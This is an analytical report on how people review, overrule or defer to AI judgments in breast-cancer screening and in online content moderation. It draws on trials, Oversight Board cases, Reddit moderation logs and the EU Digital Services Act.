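The arbitrators overruled about 4% of the AI's correct flags on screen-detected cancers, but 76% (80 of about 105) of its correct flags on interval and next-round cancers, which the original screening had missed. They overruled false alarms at almost the same rate as this second group, so their reversals barely distinguished correct early warnings from false alarms.

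The table's before-and-after figures lead to a similar conclusion, although their denominators include women whom only the first human reader had flagged, while the 73.8% covers only the AI's false recalls. In the table, the share of interval and next-round cancers due for recall fell from 33% to 8%, a relative drop of 75%.

The strong agreement on screen-detected cancers is partly circular. A cancer counts as screen-detected only if human readers recalled the woman at the time, so they had already judged it suspicious. An AI can add to human screening mainly by finding other cancers, and the arbitrators dismissed most of those.

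However, the human arm shows the same pattern. Arbitration removed about 59% of its flags on interval and next-round cancers and 60% of its false alarms. In both arms, a flag on an early cancer was about as likely to be upheld as a flag on a healthy woman, but both removal rates were roughly 15 percentage points higher in the AI arm. The arbitrators may have held the AI to a stricter standard, or its additional flags may have concerned fainter signs. The human arm's removal rate for interval and next-round cancers is imprecise because it is based on only 51 flagged cancers.

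The second human readers had also probably seen the first reader's opinion before giving their own. The case numbers of Warren's two centres closely match those of two services in the companion study on diagnostic accuracy, and both services showed the second reader the first reader's decision. A second reader who flags a woman the first reader cleared has then already considered a colleague's reasons for clearing her. The AI flagged women without that information, so more of its flags may have needed correcting.

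### Whether the arbitrators were wrong to dismiss them

In many of the 93 cases, the AI was right that the woman had cancer but marked the wrong place. Experts had located the cancer in 84 of the cases, and the AI's boxes missed it in 36 of those. An arbitrator who saw only healthy tissue in those boxes read them correctly. In another 20 cases, the AI marked the cancer but also marked something else, and in four women with more than one cancer, it located only one. In the remaining 24, it marked the cancer and nothing else.

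The arbitrators could also see earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. Three quarters of the women in the 93 cases had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have cleared some of these women because they saw no change since the previous round. The comparison may have misled them in these cases, though it presumably also helped them dismiss many of the false alarms.

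The arbitrators seem to have made few of the dismissals reluctantly. They were somewhat or very dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. At the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said that it flagged too many calcifications (small deposits of calcium, usually harmless), and twelve found it unreliable when there were earlier images to compare. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, although all had received training that included 100 cases with the answers.

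The arbitrators' caution also has a statistical defence. The AI raised about 30 false alarms for every interval or next-round cancer it flagged. If nothing on the mammograms distinguishes the two, upholding all of these flags would mean recalling about 30 healthy women for each such cancer. By comparison, the AI arm actually recalled about four women without cancer for each woman with it. A recall also might not have led to an earlier diagnosis, since the clinic would have had to find a cancer that was hard to see.

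Giving arbitrators better evidence about each flag might therefore do more good than having them trust the AI more. Warren and colleagues propose that the system show its confidence and the type of abnormality it suspects, use earlier images and draw fewer unnecessary boxes. They also mention recalling a woman without arbitration when the AI is very confident. This would prevent arbitrators from dismissing the AI's strongest flags, but would also leave them unable to correct the AI when it is confidently wrong.

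### An experiment that hid the source

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested whether readers treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's, which requires varying the source independently of the case. The study, at Strasbourg University Hospital, used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and made the final decision on every case. For each case, they saw boxes drawn by either another radiologist or a commercial AI system, chosen at random and displayed in the same style. A separate random draw decided whether they were told the source.

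The second readers added judgment of their own. With each breast counted separately and both sources combined, they reversed 213 of 446 wrong first reads (48%) and 68 of 1,314 right ones (5%). How they helped depended on the source.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reader alone | Sensitivity after the second reader | Specificity, first reader alone | Specificity after the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
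| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

Arbitrators mainly found missed cancers when a human read first and mainly removed false alarms when the AI did. The AI raised so many false alarms that final accuracy was still lower when it read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% when a human did.

When the researchers compared first reads that were equally correct, the odds that the second reader would reach the right decision were 2.14 times as high after the AI as after a radiologist (95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). If second readers corrected 40% of a colleague's errors, for example, this odds ratio would mean that they corrected 59% of the AI's, which is less than twice the rate.

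The researchers interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. The second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on large benign calcifications, which radiologists can usually recognise, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Radiologists who make a mistake have presumably ruled out the obvious explanations, so their errors may be harder for a colleague to correct.

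The effect of disclosure is better evidence about attitudes, because readers were randomly assigned to learn the source of the first reading or not. Corrections rose from 13.6% of readings when the source was hidden to 19.1% when it was disclosed. The study's abstract attributes this increase to learning that the first reader was an AI. But the results section compares all disclosed readings with all concealed ones, including those in which the first reader was a radiologist. The reported test statistic also fits 440 readings in each group, which is the total for both sources. Knowing the source seems to have helped, but the comparison does not show that the increase came from learning that the first reader was an AI.

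The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly flagged, and in all 13 the first reader was the AI. This looks like over-rejection, but distrust of AI is unlikely to explain most of it, because the second readers didn't know the source in six of the 13 cases. The cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries. The study suggests that imprecise boxes and distraction by false alarms may have contributed, as unnecessary boxes may have in the London study.

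The experiment also differs considerably from real arbitration. Every case went to a second reader, whether or not anyone disagreed, and no third person settled disputes. The readers could not consult the women's earlier mammograms, and a far higher proportion of the women had cancer than in ordinary screening. If the readers applied the same standards to a normal population, they would recall 17% to 21% of women, compared with about 4% in London. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI, which is a reason for caution about the favourable odds ratio, though the study also reports that accuracy was lower with the AI.

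### What consensus meetings do with flags from AI alone

In a live programme, an arbitrator's ruling affects a real patient. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram. If any of them flagged it, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for each combination of flags. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

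| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

The meetings recalled women flagged by both radiologists 12 times as often as women flagged only by the AI, even though the number of cancers found per 100 flags was similar. They recalled women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as those flagged only by the AI, and found half as many cancers per 100 flags. These figures are the strongest sign in any of the live programmes that radiologists reject too many of the AI's flags. They also show that radiologists don't always follow the AI when it doesn't flag a woman. When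 two radiologists had flagged a woman and the AI had not, the meeting usually recalled her, but she usually did not have cancer.

Whether the meetings should have recalled more women depends on how many cancers were among the flags they dismissed. A high rate of cancer among the recalled women does not settle this. If five of every 100 AI-only flags pointed to something visibly suspicious and the other 95 to nothing, recalling only the five would be correct, and many of those five women might have cancer. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers planned to examine the dismissed flags once enough time had passed for interval cancers to appear. They acknowledge that the low recall rate may reflect less obvious signs on the images rather than mistrust of the AI.

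A German study, PRAIM, found less resistance. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study, which took place at 12 screening sites. Its AI system included a "safety net" that showed nothing until the radiologist had read the mammogram. If the radiologist called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the system displayed an alert, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

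The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts among 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. One alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, although the other radiologist may have flagged some of these women anyway. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the system, plan to find out using two to three years of follow-up.

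The same system labelled 59% of the mammograms normal before anyone read them. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these to a consensus meeting, which recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. So people did overrule the normal label, recalling about 94 healthy women for each cancer found. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images labelled normal, compared with 30 on unlabelled images and 99 on those with a safety-net alert. The faster reading may have been efficient, but it may also have involved some automation bias.

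The third programme falls between the other two. In Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two German radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the AI's result, which became available at the consensus meeting. The AI increased the number of cases for discussion from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. The meetings therefore recalled 149 of the 861 women flagged only by the AI (17%), compared with 49% of those flagged by at least one radiologist.

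Ten of those 149 women had cancer (7%), compared with 15% of the women recalled after a radiologist's flag. This is the reverse of the Swedish result and does not suggest that the meetings required stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags. But the groups are not directly comparable, because the radiologists' group includes women whom both radiologists and the AI had flagged. Lehnen and colleagues also counted women as healthy if the meeting did not recall them, so their study cannot show how many cancers the meetings dismissed.

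Some of the differences between these programmes come from the share of mammograms each AI flags. PRAIM's safety net flagged only the most suspicious 1.5%, while the AI in the study by Lehnen and colleagues flagged 8%. The alerts in PRAIM were therefore more likely to be right, and about 24% led to a recall. Raising an AI's threshold can make reviewers appear more trusting even if their attitude hasn't changed.

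### Why readers follow the machine in some studies and reject it in others

Taib and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked, which looks like too much trust in the AI. The London arbitrators and those at the Swedish meetings seem to have trusted it too little, since they dismissed most of its flags. The difference may arise because a radiologist can reject a wrong flag after examining one spot, but can notice a missing one only by searching the whole image.

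Accepting the AI's negative result and rejecting its flag lead to the same decision, not to recall the woman. Someone who is generally reluctant to recall will therefore show automation bias on cancers that the AI missed and over-rejection on those that only the AI found. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides some support for this. Radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The two readers of each image changed 168 assessments from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of the 168 changes, 111 were correct and 57 were wrong because the woman had cancer.

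The AI flagged 276 women, more than the 251 the second reader had flagged without AI, so a lower number of AI flags does not explain this imbalance for that reader. The AI must have flagged at least 25 women whom the reader had cleared, yet the reader changed only four assessments to positive. Still, the study did not present the same image with and without a flag, so it cannot isolate the flag's effect. Reluctance to recall also does not explain why the Swedish meetings recalled most of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. In that case, the opinion of two colleagues seems to have counted for more than the absence of an AI flag.

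The timing of the AI's output is another possible explanation, and it has been tested more directly. In Pesapane's small experiment, judging the images before seeing the AI's output barely protected radiologists from its wrong recommendations. In the field, too, responses have varied when readers judged first. The radiologists in PRAIM had already called each image normal but still accepted about half the alerts. The London arbitrators had also looked at the images first, and rejected about three quarters of the AI's false alarms and early warnings.

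Arbitrators might also be more sceptical because they know that someone disagreed. At the London centre that arbitrated only disputed recalls, if only the AI flagged a woman, a colleague had already cleared her, so upholding the flag meant overruling that colleague. None of the screening studies compared arbitrators who knew of a dispute with others who saw the same images without knowing. The nearest evidence is the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, in which showing people the AI's answer only after a disagreement led them to accept more of its correct answers. This suggests that knowing about a dispute does not necessarily make people more dismissive, at least when they are laypeople reconsidering their own answers.

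Seniority fits the pattern better. Dratsch and colleagues found that very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than inexperienced ones, and arbitrators tend to be experienced. An arbitrator chosen for good specificity may also need stronger evidence before recalling a woman, whether a person or the AI flagged her. But researchers can't assign experience at random, and neither of the two studies in which second readers or arbitrators ruled on an AI's calls establishes whether experience affects the rulings. The Strasbourg experiment had only four second readers, too few to test this. The London arbitrators had between 3 and 36 years of experience, but Warren and colleagues do not compare their rulings by experience.

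The rarity of cancer may explain much of the difference between experiments and practice. Of the 8,732 London arbitrations, 93% concerned healthy women, so an arbitrator had good reason to expect any given flag to be false. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, half the women had cancer. Without AI, the radiologists recalled 33% of the healthy women, compared with 2% when the same mammograms had gone through ordinary screening. They didn't know the proportion of cancers, but may have sensed that it was high. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because ordinary screening involved different radiologists, who could also consult earlier mammograms and the women's medical histories.

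It is still uncertain whether radiologists hold an AI's flag to a higher standard than a colleague's. Only one of these screening studies hid the source of the flags at random. Its second readers dismissed about as many of the AI's correct flags when they didn't know the source as when they did, which suggests that the flags themselves were unconvincing. The Swedish figures suggest that radiologists do hold the AI to a higher standard, but what the AI flagged may have been harder to see. Goulas and colleagues avoided this problem by telling teachers that the same mark came from either a colleague or an algorithm. A screening service could do the same with old mammograms whose outcomes are known, by showing arbitrators identical boxes under different labels and comparing how many cancers they dismiss.

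## How disagreements reach people in content moderation

In essay scoring and breast screening, organisations often plan for two judgments of the same item. On online platforms, a classifier usually judges a post first and alone. A person sees the post only if the classifier's confidence is low, a user reports it, its author appeals against its removal, or two reviewers reach opposite decisions. A report or an appeal can also be a disagreement with the classifier, but it depends on a user choosing to make it, and that user may have a stake in the result.

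### The path of one post

Suppose a woman uploads a video of a street attack with a caption condemning the attack. A classifier scores the video below the threshold for removal, so it stays up. A viewer reports it, and a moderator who overlooks the caption takes it down. The woman appeals, and a second moderator reads the caption and restores the video. If the platform has a rule for conflicts between moderators, more senior staff may review the case. Otherwise, the second moderator's decision stands.

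In content moderation, each judgment replaces the one before it, whereas an exam board would compare or average them. The outcome therefore depends on which judgment comes last. Each way a case can reach a human reviewer leaves different errors undiscovered.

| What brings in a person | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| The classifier's low confidence | Mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence |
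| A user's report | Wrongly removed posts, which other users can no longer see, and harmful posts whose viewers approve of them |
| An author's appeal | Harmful posts left up, and wrong removals that the author accepts |
| A conflict between two reviewers | Mistakes both reviewers make, and any post that only one person reviews |

### The Pakistani parliament speech

One well-documented case passed through most of these stages. In May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a video on Facebook of a politician addressing Pakistan's parliament. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the politician said that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats" were hanged. The case later went to the Oversight Board, a body funded by Meta that makes binding rulings on individual posts. The Oversight Board's *Reporting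 on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes what happened:

1. Between June and September 2023, Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times, and each flag created a report for review.
2. Ordinary moderators reviewed two of the 45 reports. The first moderator found no violation, and the second found that the post broke the rules on violence and incitement.
3. The outlet's account was in cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts an extra review. The post therefore stayed up while it waited for one.
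4. Meta's policy and subject experts decided that the post did not break the rules.
5. Meta referred the case to the Board, which agreed in April 2024.

The 45 flags are much weaker evidence than 45 independent opinions would be, because they all came from one company's systems assessing the same post. The account's status triggered the extra review, not the conflict between the two moderators. If an ordinary user had posted the same video, the second moderator's decision would presumably have removed it, even though a colleague had already cleared it.

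New information entered mainly at the fourth step. Meta told the Board that its expert teams consider context in more detail than ordinary moderators can. The teams considered that the outlet had shared ten minutes of the speech, had no ties to the politician and had no history of inciting violence. They also noted that the politician was comparing the hangings to a myth about human sacrifice in ancient Egypt, which suggested exaggeration rather than a threat. The Board then added advice from linguistic and cultural experts, who said that Pakistani politicians commonly use such provocative language. It also noted that the politician had named no specific targets and had included himself among those who should be sacrificed.

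However, the second moderator may not have needed any of this expertise. Meta's internal guidelines already allowed violent statements in posts that raise awareness, such as news reports, and the Board found that this exception covered the post even if the speech counted as incitement. A careful second reading by someone who knew the exception and recognised the post as a news report might have been enough.

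### When reviewers agree, and when experts don't

In an earlier case, Meta removed a post by a popular Urdu-language newspaper in India, although the company's rules allowed reporting on the group concerned. The Oversight Board reports that two human reviewers made this mistake and that Meta could not explain why, because it did not require moderators to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation. Because the two reviewers agreed, a rule that sends disagreements to another person would not have helped.

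Meta had another safeguard, a queue called HIPO for removals that are likely to be mistakes, but nobody reviewed this post there. Meta attributed this to the number of Urdu-speaking reviewers and the low priority score its automated systems had given the post. According to the Oversight Board, Meta recognised the error only after the Board took up the user's appeal. The Board recommended that Meta increase the queue's capacity in all languages and review how the queue ranks likely errors.

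More expertise doesn't always settle a case either. The Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024) concerns a video that 67 users reported over 18 months. Automated and human reviews found no violation and left it up. A separate system then flagged the video because it was likely to go viral, and staff with language and policy expertise examined it. Meta's policy team removed it for breaking the rules on child sexual exploitation. A majority of the Board concluded that Meta should have left it up because it was newsworthy.

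By then, people had viewed the video about 21.8 million times. The 67 reports had not changed the outcome, and the people who did change it were brought in because of a prediction about the video's popularity. This kind of trigger sends experts the posts that could do the most harm, but it does not measure how likely the earlier decision is to be wrong.

### Users, AI and professionals on the same comments

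*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares human and machine decisions about comments on the American news site AOL, which gives a better idea than individual cases of how often the two disagree. OpenWeb, the company that runs the comment sections, asked 863 registered users whether to publish or remove 10 comments that raised concerns such as hate speech, violence or personal attacks. Barnoy compared the resulting 8,588 decisions with the original decisions of OpenWeb's AI system and its professional moderators.

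The professionals were the strictest, publishing five of the 10 comments. The AI's initial decision was to publish seven, and users chose to publish in 66% of their decisions. The AI and the professionals disagreed on four comments, one of which involved doxxing, the exposure of someone's private information.

| Comment | AI | Professional | Users who would publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing | Publish | Block | 77.7% |
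| Sexually explicit | Publish | Block | 66.6% |
| Hate speech | Publish | Block | 58% |
| Hate speech | Hold for approval | Publish | 50.3% |

Users agreed with the AI in 65% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54%. Much of this gap arises because the users and the AI both published more often than the professionals did. Publishing rates alone would produce 56% agreement with the AI and 50% with the professionals, which accounts for about six percentage points of the gap.

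Barnoy does not report whether the professionals saw the AI's decision. They may have been able to infer it, because comments the AI favoured publishing were already live, while those it held needed approval first. They showed little sign of following it, since they agreed with the AI on six comments out of 10 and chance alone would produce five. But 10 comments, selected as typical examples of problem categories, are far too few to show whether the professionals followed the AI or to estimate how often they disagree with it in general.

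In this system, a professional moderator's ruling was final whether or not it matched the AI's, so a disagreement did not bring in another person. The AI's decision determined only whether readers could see the comment while it waited for a moderator.

The study also shows why moderation has no equivalent of a biopsy result. Users explained 38% of their decisions to publish by saying the comment was not toxic, and another 35% by saying it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. Users who gave the second reason may agree with a professional about what a comment means but disagree about whether to publish it. Barnoy does not treat the professionals' decisions as the correct standard, because professionals also have to manage the company's legal and reputational risks. Without an agreed standard, one cannot calculate the overturning rates.

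### Disputes among Reddit's moderators

Reddit leaves most moderation to volunteers, who run separate communities called subreddits and can reverse one another's decisions. They also use bots, many of which remove comments containing certain words. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 subreddits over five years. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it.

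Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it had removed the content 95% of the time, and people often restored it. One bot removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren", which was part of a filter for a banned topic. Another removed a joke about body fat because it included "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms. Unlike the filter, a person can read the sentence and correct such mistakes.

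The share of disagreement that comes from bots is less clear. Alipour and colleagues report that 46% of the actions in disputed cases were in cases involving at least one bot, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

Neither figure is the bots' error rate, because the researchers studied only cases in which someone had reversed an earlier action. Bots took about 1.9 million actions, and the disputed cases contained about 578,000 actions by people and bots together. Even if bots had taken all of those, at least two thirds of the bots' actions would have gone undisputed. Some of these were presumably correct, but others may have stood because no human looked at them.

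Human decisions can also go unexamined. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier audits in which moderators rejudged comments from large subreddits and differed from the community's original decisions 26% and 28% of the time. The audits covered different communities from the Reddit study, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the logs miss many potential disagreements. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that moderators are very rarely aware of each other's decisions.

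When two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But they treat the last action as the right one, so the finding could equally mean that senior moderators tend to get their way. The difference is also small for a group that includes people who have moderated for years.

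Disputes between people seem to differ from corrections of bots. The researchers asked language models to predict the final decision from the comment, the subreddit's description and its rules. On a measure where guessing scores about 0.5, the best model scored 0.59 on disputes involving bots but only 0.51 on disputes between people. The gap makes sense if many bot errors are obvious from the text, while disputes between people depend on a user's intentions or on how strict the community wants to be.

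Alipour and colleagues conclude that better models may not solve the second kind of dispute. The models they tested, including GPT-5 Mini, are now well behind the best available, so the scores are little guide to what current models can do. But even a model that predicted every final decision correctly would only be predicting which moderator prevailed. The sample consists mainly of political and controversial subreddits that chose to publish their logs, and it ends in November 2022.

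### Predicting a disagreement before it happens

If most comments get only one human judgment, a platform can't rely on a second one to reveal disagreements. Venire, a system Koshy and colleagues designed for Reddit, tries to predict them instead. A model trained on past decisions estimates how each moderator would rule on a new comment. When it predicts a disagreement, it recommends a panel. The case then stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see other votes until they cast their own, which keeps them from anchoring on a colleague's decision.

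The researchers first tested the idea on 107,620 comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. They picked one rating at random as the initial decision. For comments sent to a panel, they added a second rating and, if the first two differed, a third. They measured how often the result matched the majority of all five raters.

The most effective rule sent a comment to a panel when the initial human decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted. This is a form of review triggered by disagreement, in which the machine's judgment is a prediction of human opinion. The rule sent just over 30% of comments to a panel, and decisions were nearly as consistent as if a panel had reviewed every comment.

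Sending the comments on which the model expected the most disagreement did not seem to improve consistency. Koshy and colleagues explain that on a very controversial comment, another opinion is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. The arithmetic for five raters shows the difference:

| How the five raters split | One rater matches the majority | A panel of three matches the majority |
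|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 70% |

A panel helps more when one person disagrees with a clear majority than when the whole group is divided. It may still help a divided group, since moderators who discover a split can clarify their rules. In the simulation, panels assigned by predicted disagreement uncovered more conflicts than randomly assigned ones.

The model was not especially good at identifying comments that divided raters. Without knowing which five people had rated a comment, it predicted with 70% accuracy whether they would split 3 to 2. Only about 30% of comments split the raters that way, so predicting "no split" every time would have been about as accurate.

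A second test was closer to real moderation. Crowdworkers applied a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a debating subreddit, and the model trained on only 3,280 comments. Panels had to review about 60% of comments to come close to the consistency of reviewing them all. The savings were much smaller than in the first test, though the model still did better than random selection. Both tests measured agreement with a majority of crowdworkers, so they can show whether Venire makes decisions more consistent but not whether the decisions are better.

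Finally, six moderators from other communities tried the system for about 20 minutes each, acting as new members of the r/ChangeMyView team. Most considered starting a panel when the model disagreed with them. Four also said they would skip a panel when it agreed, usually to spare others the work. This is a sensible way to save time, but if the model has learned a bias from the team's past decisions and the moderator shares it, nobody else will review the comment.

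Half the participants felt that the predictions did not sway their decisions to approve or remove content. But one participant said that when they were unsure about a case and the model's confidence seemed high, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that moderators could be biased without realising it, and that interviews cannot rule this out.

### Showing moderators where to look

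Other designs show moderators the machine's output from the start. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of two versions at Google, where moderators have limited time for each video and hundreds of detailed rules to apply. The first version showed a graph of the model's scores along the video's timeline. The second marked segments that might break a rule, and moderators could accept or reject each one.

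To measure accuracy, the researchers had two ordinary moderators and a more experienced reviewer judge each video, and treated the experienced reviewer's decision as correct. On a sample of ordinary traffic, the graphs increased precision (the share of flagged videos that broke a rule) by about 10% and sensitivity by 1%. Marked segments increased precision by a further 10% and sensitivity by 6%. These are relative changes, and the study does not give the underlying levels, so a 10% increase could mean a rise from 50% to 55% or from 80% to 88%.

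Deodhar and colleagues found little evidence of automation bias. Moderators accepted 35% of the marked segments, close to the 40% that the researchers had intended to be correct. But an acceptance rate, like an override rate, doesn't show whether moderators accepted the correct marks, because accepting 35% at random would produce the same figure.

More encouragingly, 56% of the violations that moderators marked did not overlap with any of the model's suggestions, so they were still searching for themselves. Even so, they might have found more without the suggestions. The most useful test would compare how many of the violations the model missed are found by moderators with and without the system, as Taib and colleagues did for cancers that an AI had missed. The overall gain in sensitivity makes it less likely that the system greatly reduced this number, but a smaller reduction is still possible.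 The experienced reviewers' judgments may not have been fully independent either, since the paper describes them as looking beyond the model's suggestions, which implies that they may have seen those suggestions.

### Letting people choose where the machine may act

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues moved the human judgment to before the model goes into use. People search through comments, see how the model classifies them and write rules for when to trust it. A moderator might notice that it handles comments containing "stupid" well and add that word to a list. The system then reports a comment only if it contains a listed word and the model classifies it as toxic. Other comments can go to a person or a different model, though in the experiment the system ignored them.

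The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers to write such rules. Half worked with Wikipedia comments like those the model was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, which it was not trained on. In both groups, adding the rules made the model's reports more precise. The combination was also better than keyword rules without a model for Wikipedia, but not for Reddit, because the model was too inaccurate there for the rules to compensate.

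The Reddit results also show a weakness of confidence routing. Even among comments the model rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, only 58% of its reports were correct. A platform that trusted those scores would have let the model act alone on many of its mistakes. The scores don't reveal this problem, but people can notice it by examining how the model behaves on their own community's comments.

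Delegation of this kind avoids automation bias in individual decisions, because nobody has to decide whether to follow the model's answer. But it also removes the person who might have disagreed, so if the rules authorise the system to hide comments, any mistake it makes within them stands unless a user objects. The people who write the rules can also rely on the model too much, for example by approving a word after reading only a few comments. Explanations of which words had influenced the model helped participants find rules faster, but there was only weak evidence that they improved the experience.

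### What EU law requires when a user complains

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a minimum for human involvement at the complaint stage. Article 20 requires online platforms, except most small companies, to let users challenge moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months. Users can challenge the removal of their own posts or a platform's refusal to act on a post they reported.

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The original decision to remove a post can still be fully automated, so the law guarantees human involvement only if someone complains.

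The wording excludes a system that rejects complaints with no human involvement, but it does not say that the person must judge the post before seeing the machine's result, or must be someone other than the original moderator. If software recommended outcomes and staff confirmed nearly all of them after a glance, the arrangement might look compliant, but it would not meet the EDPS's standard that human involvement must improve decisions. The platform would also have difficulty meeting Article 20(4), which requires it to handle complaints diligently and to reverse decisions when a complaint gives sufficient grounds.

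A complaint can add information that neither the classifier nor the first moderator may have had. The person who posted can explain that a phrase is a joke or that a video documents a crime. If the reviewer reads this explanation, a complaint has an advantage over a second reading of the same post.

### What appeal reversal rates can show

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. The reversal rate may differ from the overall error rate because only some users appeal, and those who do are unlikely to be typical.

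Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Half the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong removals they see and 10% of the correct ones. The table shows what happens if 5% or 20% of the users who broke the rules also appeal.

| | 5% of rule-breakers appeal | 20% of rule-breakers appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 950 | 2,300 |
| Decisions reversed | 445 | 580 |
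| Reversal rate | 47% | 25% |
| Wrong removals corrected | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |

In both cases, the platform wrongly removed 10% of the posts, and appeals corrected 40% of those errors. The reversal rate fell by almost half only because more people with weak cases appealed. This could happen if the platform made its appeal button easier to find, which would be an improvement.

A low reversal rate can also mean that reviewers repeat the original mistake, as the two reviewers of the Urdu newspaper's post did. If the figures cover only appeals by authors, they exclude harmful posts that the platform left up. Reports of harmful posts are also selective, because someone must first see the post and object to it.

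Reversal rates are more informative when many appeals concern the same item. According to The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, Meta added a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to a database of banned images, and its systems then removed copies automatically. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. Since the appeals concerned the same picture, this was strong evidence that it should not have been in the database.

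Meta left the mistaken entry in its database of content to remove until the Oversight Board took up the case. Reviewers kept restoring individual posts while the system removed new copies, and successful appeals did not help people who had not appealed. The Board warned that such databases "can amplify the impact of incorrect decisions by individual human reviewers". If Meta had grouped reversals by the database entry that caused the removal, a handful of appeals could have exposed the mistake. To estimate its overall error rate, a platform would need to draw a random sample of all posts, including those nobody had reported or appealed, and have people judge them without seeing the original decisions.

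## What volume, rarity and time pressure do to review

Nobody reviewed the Urdu newspaper's post in Meta's queue of likely mistakes, partly because Meta had too few Urdu-speaking reviewers. An overloaded queue can also fail less visibly, when reviewers reach every case but give each one too little attention.

### How the machine's threshold sets the workload

Suppose that each month a screening service reads 10,000 mammograms, its radiologists flag 500, and its arbitrators have 20 hours for disputes. An AI also gives each mammogram a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold that the service chooses. The number of disputes is the radiologists' flags plus the AI's flags, minus twice the number of mammograms that both flag.

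| AI's threshold | Flagged by the AI | Flagged by both | Disputes | Time per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 100 | 600 | 120 seconds |
| Medium | 600 | 150 | 800 | 90 seconds |
| Loose | 1,200 | 200 | 1,300 | 55 seconds |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds 900 flags. Of these, 800 are for women the radiologist cleared, and each creates a dispute. The other 100 are for women the radiologist also flagged, and each removes a dispute. The arbitrators end up with more than twice as many cases and less than half as much time for each.

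*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* uses the records of about 125,000 women from five NHS services to estimate the effect of replacing the second reader with AI.

| | Two human readers | AI as second reader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening reads before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
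| Total reader time, in screening reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The last row counts one arbitration as five screening reads, because earlier research had timed an arbitration at 132 seconds and a screening read at 25. Counted this way, arbitration grows from 13% of the readers' work to 32%. The saving doesn't depend much on the exact ratio, since it would disappear only if an arbitration took as long as about 25 screening reads.

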